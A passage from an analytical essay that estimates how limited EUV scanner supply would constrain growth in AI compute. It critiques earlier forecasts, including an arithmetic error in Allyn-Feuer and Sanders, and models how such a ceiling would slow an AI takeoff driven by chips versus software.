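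Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. Multiplying by 1.35 for better chips gives growth in computing power of 1.69 times a year, almost the same as the 1.65 calculated from scanner deliveries. Dean based his estimate on how fast TSMC expands, not on scanner counts. The agreement is encouraging, but both results use the same 1.35 for better chips.

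In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI compute would reach 435 GW in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, says that the group now expects slower growth and will publish a lower forecast. An earlier draft of that page gives the new figure as 300 GW, but the published version omits it, so the number may change before the AI Futures Project publishes its own account.

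Both totals fit under the ceiling, but the higher one would take more EUV capacity from other chip buyers. The world had about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, so reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 means adding 405 GW in five years. If ASML delivers as many scanners as planned, that would take 35% of all EUV exposures at 2.2 scanners per gigawatt, or 55% at Patel's figure of 3.4. Reaching 300 GW would take 23 to 37%, which is close to AI's estimated share in 2026, so it would require hardly any further shift of capacity from phones and PCs.

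Despite the revision, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for the "automated coder" earlier in its update for the first quarter of 2026, in one case from late 2029 to mid 2028. It defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI coders. By then, scanners will probably have only just begun to limit chip output.

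### A forecast checked against scanners

Europe 2031 names EUV lithography as the main reason for slower growth in AI compute. It forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 3.4 times in the past to about 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by the end of the forecast. It cites Epoch AI's data on the power that AI chips draw for the slowdown so far, so these rates appear to measure growth in gigawatts. Growth measured in operations would be higher.

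Europe 2031 uses the scanner calculation to check its 370 GW forecast, not to derive it. It assumes about 700 scanners by 2031, following Patel, and calculates that they could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards if all their capacity went to AI. Half their capacity would produce 390 to 430 GW. Since 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, the forecast requires about 340 GW of new chips, which is well below that limit.

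The forecast fits under the ceiling here because of the 50% share, however. At the 30% share that Haubert expects for 2030, the same scanners would support only 234 to 261 GW of AI chips, well short of the forecast 340 GW. The forecast would also fit at 30% if a gigawatt takes 2.2 scanners and ASML delivers what it now plans, because the scanners could then support about 460 GW over the six years.

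The final growth rate of 1.25 also results partly from the method. The draft took the AI Futures Project's 300 GW for 2030 and extended it by one year with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off. That gives 73 GW of new capacity in 2031, about two thirds of the 112 GW that scanners could support with 30% of exposures going to AI. Later on the curve, yearly additions shrink towards zero. Scanner supply gives no reason to expect that, because installed scanners keep printing wafers every year.

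Patel and Haubert also count scanners, but both started from the chip industry. Forecasts of AI progress itself used the idea earlier, though the first careful use contained a mistake.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must happen for it to exist by 2043, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied:

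0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.4%

The 0.46 is the estimated chance that the world builds enough chips and power plants. It is based on how many wafers AI would need to do a tenth of the world's work, assuming that by 2038 chips are 100 times as efficient as an H100. Running the AI systems would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers, and training them could take between 20,000 and a billion.

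They then estimated how many wafers the industry could make for AI. An EUV scanner prints about 160 wafers an hour, they wrote, works 84% of the time, and a logic wafer needs about 20 EUV steps:

160 × 24 × 365 × 0.84 / 20 = 59,000 wafers per scanner per year

They rounded this to 60,000. The world had about 150 EUV scanners, so they concluded that the industry could make about 2 million GPU wafers a year if half of its capacity went to A100 and H100 GPUs. They were reassured by a separate estimate, based on reports of TSMC's and Samsung's production, that the world made about 2 million 5 nm wafers a year.

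The figure of 2 million wafers doesn't follow from the paper's inputs. Half of the 150 scanners is 75, and at 59,000 wafers each they would make 4.4 million. Only 34 scanners are needed to make 2 million. According to the paper, ASML expected to ship 55 scanners in 2022. Half of those would make 1.6 million wafers, so the estimate may be based on one year's shipments instead of the installed base.

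The paper also estimates that, at this rate, making one GPU for every person on Earth would take 20 years, which fits neither total. With the paper's figure of 50 GPUs per wafer, it would take about 80 years at 2 million wafers a year. Twenty years is roughly right only if all 150 scanners print nothing but GPUs.

Their two estimates therefore agree by accident. Their inputs imply 8.8 million wafers a year for the whole fleet, more than four times the 2 million from production reports. Noticing this gap might have led them to question the scanner speed. Their figures amount to 1.18 million exposures per scanner a year, whereas ASML's count for 2022 gives an average of about 340,000. At that rate, half of the 150 scanners would have made 1.3 million wafers with 20 exposures each, so their mistaken total was closer to this figure than the correct product of their inputs was. A footnote in the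 same paper uses 5,000 production hours a year and 15 exposures per wafer, which implies 750,000 exposures per scanner, a rate that busy fabs could plausibly reach.

The mistake has almost no effect on the final probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated seven levels of need as equally likely and guessed the chance of meeting each one.

| Wafers needed | Wafers per year, over five years | Chance of enough wafers | Chance of enough power | Both |
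|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | under 20,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | over 200 million | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

The average of the last column is 46%. A higher estimate of present capacity would mainly affect the row with 2 million wafers a year. Raising that row's chance of enough wafers from 50% to 100% would increase the average only to about 50%, and the final answer from 0.40% to 0.43%.

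Even if enough chips and power were certain to be available, the probability of transformative AGI would be only 0.9%. The 16% factor for running costs lowers the result most, and it reflects the paper's estimate of how much computation a human-level system would need. The paper is sometimes useful for scanner arithmetic, but its conclusion doesn't depend on a shortage of scanners.

Production for AI has grown far faster than they expected. They estimated, very roughly by their own account, that Nvidia was using about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023, and that reaching 2 million would take 15 years of 36% annual growth. The four largest designers used about 400,000 wafers in 2025. All AI chips, including CPUs and networking chips, probably use about 1.45 million in 2026. If wafer supply grows 22% in 2027 and AI's share grows 20%, AI's wafer use will pass 2 million that year. They had given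 even odds of reaching that level in the late 2030s.

Most of this increase came from reallocation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that Nvidia's output could in theory rise about a hundredfold if it took over the wafers going into phones and laptops. Much of that gain is now used up, so the next row of their table will be harder to reach. Making twenty million AI logic wafers a year, with the matching memory, would take about 1,750 scanners at 600,000 exposures each. If ASML delivers 110 a year and chipmakers retire none, the whole fleet will reach 1,690 at the end of 2038. Faster scanners would help, but AI would still need a large part of the fleet, and 10% seems a reasonable guess for that row.

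### Forecasts with other limits

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify human capital as the main limit on chip manufacturing over the next decade. They conclude that growth in manufacturing alone is unlikely to give the world more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034. Scanner supply sets a far lower limit. A terawatt of Rubin chips, at 3.5 kW each including the rest of the data centre, could perform about 1.6 × 10^32 8-bit operations in a year, so it would need more than 6,000 years to reach 10^36.

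In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. He argues that money is the limit, because companies can't keep increasing their spending on a single training system at the present rate. Scanner supply would produce a milder slowdown. If the leading developer's compute now grows 3.4 times a year, as Dean estimated, and later grows only 1.65 times a year, each further tenfold increase would take 2.4 times as long.

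Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also expects AI progress to slow, but for reasons unrelated to how many chips fabs can make. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that every way of using more compute requires exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains. This applies to pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, to reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and to letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

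Ord thinks developers can still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expects only a small slowdown in 2026, partly because of those increases and "a lump of new compute coming in". He also thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks whose results a computer can check, so benchmarks overstate progress on other tasks. The argument weakens if developers find a new way to turn compute into capability, which he accepts is possible.

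Chip supply matters to Ord's argument in one way: the more compute an improvement requires, the longer a slowdown in supply delays it. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. A millionfold increase takes 15 years if compute grows 2.5 times a year, and 28 years if it grows 1.65 times a year. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, and a developer could also shorten them by temporarily using a larger share of its chips for training.

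## How would the ceiling shape an AI takeoff?

A shortage of scanners would slow a takeoff that depends on making more chips, because even a fourfold rise in deliveries only doubles the number of scanners in two years. It would matter much less in a takeoff driven by better software, unless AI research needs ever more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

### Three feedback loops

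In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI can improve its software, for example by finding better training algorithms. It can improve chip technology, meaning chip designs and manufacturing processes. It can also help produce more chips, by building and running fabs and the machines inside them. Each makes AI more capable, and more capable AI then does the same work faster.

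The scanner ceiling limits chip production directly. It limits chip technology only in part, because a better design gets more compute from the same number of exposures. If a new process needs more exposures per wafer, as N2 does, the extra exposures offset some of its gain. Software improvements need no scanners unless finding them takes more and more compute.

The loops also work at different speeds. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, measures "effective compute", or raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software immediately raises the effective compute of every installed chip, while a better chip design helps only in chips made afterwards. Extra scanners take longer still, because fabs have to install them before they can print anything.

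Suppose that at the end of 2028 there are 590 scanners and 100 units of AI chips, and that fabs add 50 units in 2029. The table shows how much each doubling would raise effective compute above what it would otherwise be. It doesn't account for chips wearing out or the time it takes to design new ones.

| What doubles at the end of 2028 | Extra effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
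| Software efficiency | 100% | 100% |
| Performance of new chips | 33% | 52% |
| Scanner deliveries, from 110 to 220 a year | none | 4% |

### How takeoff models represent hardware

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early formal model of takeoff, and GATE's link between compute and automation comes from it. In both models, AI systems trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of all work tasks. The "FLOP gap" is the number of factors of ten between the training compute at which AI starts to affect the economy noticeably and the training compute at which it can do every task. Takeoff is faster when this gap is narrower and when effective compute grows more quickly, which depends partly on chip supply.

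In GATE, money buys compute, and spending on research makes hardware better. Before physical limits come into play, hardware efficiency H (operations per year per dollar) grows at the rate

growth in H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is, φ describes how much harder or easier improvements become as hardware gets better, and λ measures the return to extra spending. The stock of compute loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence.

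Rapid expansion costs more per chip. If g is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the cost per unit rises by the factor

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

where a and χ set how steep the increase is. GATE uses values of χ above 2, partly because a fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and depends on specialised equipment. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen only for illustration, adding 50% to the stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times as much, and adding 300% costs 7 times as much.

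These equations have no separate variable for fabs or scanners, and they allow any growth rate if investors pay enough. A steep cost curve can represent a shortage, but not the delay between paying for a scanner and getting chips from it. The only hard limit on the stock is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, set by the heat that computers give off. That is more than a million times what a terawatt of Rubin chips could do in 8-bit arithmetic.

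The 30% depreciation makes a scanner shortage more serious than it would be if chips lasted forever. With a stock of 100 and constant production of 50 a year, the stock reaches 144 after three years instead of 250, and it can never exceed 167.

AI 2027 instead relies on Dean's forecast, which sets the growth of chip production in advance. The forecast allows for a limit on fabs after 2027, but doesn't derive that limit from scanner supply or calculate how much AI might loosen it.

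Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the software loop with compute held constant after AI takes over AI research. Total AI progress, which today comes from both chips and software, could still easily average more than three times its recent pace over one year. More than ten times is possible, but thirty times would take a major change in how AI works. A scanner ceiling could hardly change these results, because constant compute is already a stricter limit.

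In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe the production loop, in which AI could first direct human workers and later run factories where robots build more robots. They expect this loop to start after AI has begun to accelerate its own software, and to go more slowly at first. Their growth rates are for physical production in general and include no separate limit for fabs or chipmaking tools.

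### Does software progress need more compute?

AI research involves thinking of ideas and testing them in experiments, which use chips to train trial models. If thinking can replace experiments, a company with a million AI researchers can make up for a chip shortage by choosing its experiments better or running smaller ones. If it can't, most of those researchers will be waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the equation

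improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and F combines research compute K with research labour L. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises with A.

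If the number of chips is fixed and σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1 instead, growth becomes explosive only when φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

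A second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew. This version gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate is weaker because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, and the number of large experiments a company can run is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took only about 10%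 of its research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calculates the return to research from growth rates at an AI lab. Research compute grows at a rate of 1.3 a year, labour at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 (these appear to be continuous growth rates, at which 1.1 means a tripling each year). If compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third, combined inputs grow at 1.15, and the return is 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96. If AI multiplies only labour, the return falls to about 0.32. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising research teams' compute budgets to test such assumptions.

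In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson replies to the view that limited compute would stop a software takeoff. He quotes Epoch AI's version, which is that if experiments and insight are complements, software progress can accelerate only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, but pointed out that such complementarity is common in other industries.

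If σ is 0.7, for example, and the equation gives compute and labour equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort only fivefold. After that, effort could grow only as fast as compute, so scanner supply would limit software progress too.

One objection is that such formulas break down over very large changes. For a world whose only computer is a person with an abacus, they would imply that modern GPUs could make AI research only a few times faster. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth accept that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel and that training each new generation takes time. They expect both constraints to slow progress but find plausible ways around them.

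*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* places the main disagreement in how research proceeds as software nears the maximum intelligence that given hardware can support. Nobody can measure this yet, and it is where the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu differ most from the AI Futures Project.

### The latest estimate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to know σ. They ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity today. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with compute and human labour held constant, if

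return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the last factor at 6.5. One extra point on the index then has to raise research effort by at least 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

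The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only 9% per point, which puts the product at a little under 0.6. They also say the gain per point has been rising. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

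Their paper also contains two mechanisms through which scanners could matter. In a larger version of the model, better AI earns more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute improves AI. The model assumes that a 1% rise in output or revenue adds 1% to the rate at which compute accumulates. That can be right for a single company, which can outbid others for chips. It is too optimistic for the whole industry when scanners are scarce. If spending doubled and chip production rose only 20%, the response would be about a quarter of what the model assumes, and the part of the loop that runs through chips would be about a quarter as strong. (This last step is inference; Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss scanners.)

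The other mechanism is that some algorithms only help large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. However good the algorithms become, capability can't exceed T². If training compute grew 2.5 times a year, this limit would rise 6.3-fold each year. At the 1.65 times a year that scanner supply might allow, it would rise only 2.7-fold. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

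### If scanner deliveries doubled every year

The table assumes that AI helps ASML and its suppliers enough for deliveries to double every year after 2028. ASML has announced no such increase, and the table only illustrates how a large stock of scanners responds to faster deliveries.

| End of year | Deliveries | Scanners | Growth in scanners | Scanners if deliveries stay at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
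| 2028 | 110 | 590 | 23% | 590 |
| 2029 | 220 | 810 | 37% | 700 |
| 2030 | 440 | 1,250 | 54% | 810 |
| 2031 | 880 | 2,130 | 70% | 920 |

Deliveries quadruple in two years, but the fleet only grows to 2.1 times its original size. Its capacity grows to almost 2.5 times the original if the new machines process 260 wafers per hour and the old ones average about 200.

The effect on chips is smaller because each year's scanners mostly add to the next year's production. Counting scanners alone, the industry would make 26% more chips from 2029 to 2031 than with constant deliveries. With the faster machines, it would make a third more. The stock of running chips would grow by even less, since it also includes chips made before 2029.

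Even this path is optimistic. Building 440 scanners a year, at 18 mirrors each, would take almost 8,000 precision mirrors, compared with about 1,200 for this year's deliveries. Even if ASML cut assembly to 15 weeks, it would have about 127 machines in its clean rooms at any time, compared with roughly 28 now. Chipmakers would also need fabs to put the scanners in.

Work on automated industry suggests that growth could eventually be faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could give physical output a one-time boost of about tenfold by instructing human workers. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work would double it again. After that, they think the number of robots could initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Damon Binder reaches a similar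 figure in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, using data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy with free labour could reproduce itself.

For the scanner fleet to double in 2029, ASML would have to deliver 590 machines, more than five times its plan for the year before. A tenfold increase in deliveries, to 1,100, would nearly triple the fleet. But Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and a tenfold gain in ordinary manual work may not carry over to polishing mirrors for EUV optics. AI could perhaps shorten the years of training a mirror specialist needs, which would help most if skill, rather than machinery, limits production. No evidence on that seems to be public.

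Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* reports that Davidson and MacAskill nevertheless think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. If they are right, limited scanner supply would delay the production loop for a few years, and then scanner supply would be among the things growing fastest.

### What could AI get from the scanners already installed?

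AI could also help fabs get more output from the machines they already have. The table gives rough gains inferred from earlier estimates, but nobody has shown that AI can achieve them.

| Change | Possible gain in AI compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More exposures per scanner | 1.4 times | from 55% of rated speed to the 76% of the best recorded week |
| Fewer exposures per logic wafer | up to 1.3 times | the change from N3B to N3E |
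| Higher die yield | 1.2 times | from 70% to 85% |
| Better chip design | 1.7 times | B200 to Rubin in 8-bit, without the gains from more transistors and a faster clock |
| All four | up to 3.8 times | |

Scanners that limit production have little idle time left, so the gain in exposures would have to come from machines that are already busy. Running every machine at 76% of its rated speed would require less downtime and probably lower doses. AI might help reduce downtime quickly by predicting faults or scheduling wafers better, but a lower dose requires a more sensitive resist, which chemists have to make and fabs have to test on real wafers.

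Some of these gains overlap, because cutting exposures usually raises the dose. Memory also reduces the total gain, because DRAM takes about 60% of the exposures for a gigawatt of AI chips. If only logic makers improved their yield and exposure counts, the combined gain would be about 2.8 times.

A gain of 2.8 to 3.8 times is larger than two years of doubling deliveries would add, and most of it could come sooner. But it would take months to reach finished chips, and it happens only once. If AI compute were doubling every year, these improvements would sustain that pace for a year and a half to two years without any new scanners. After that, growth would need more machines, faster machines, or further advances in chip design.

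### How much would the ceiling slow a takeoff?

The ceiling's effect on a takeoff depends heavily on how fast software improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the FLOP gap is a factor of 10,000 and that training compute grows as fast as chip production. The table compares today's growth in chip production, 2.5 times a year, with the 1.65 times a year that might remain once AI's share of wafers stops rising.

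| Software progress | Time to cross the gap at 2.5 times a year | At 1.65 times a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 years | 18.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 times a year, as in recent years | 4.6 years | 5.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 27 times a year | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 3 months |

In the last row, AI makes as much software progress in one year as was recently made in three, and slower chip growth hardly matters. Progress that fast is far from certain. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

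The argument that the ceiling would slow a takeoff is strongest if software research needs ever more experiments, or if better algorithms help only in larger training runs. The last row of the table would then be out of reach, because software could not improve that fast without more chips. AI companies would have plenty of money by then, but extra money would add few scanners for the first year or two. Scanners are also likely to become the main limit on leading-edge chips around the end of 2028, when a takeoff could be starting. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by then.

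However, a takeoff would begin with the chips already in data centres, and existing scanners would keep producing more. A developer could speed up its research by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments. AI companies could also outbid other buyers for existing wafer capacity. If AI's share of exposures starts at 30%, this could in principle triple AI chip output.

The second argument seems stronger for the first year or so of a takeoff, since none of those steps has to wait for ASML. It becomes weaker later, because companies would run out of chips to reassign and buyers to outbid. If AI still needed much more compute after that, growth would depend on how many scanners ASML and its suppliers had started building two or three years earlier.
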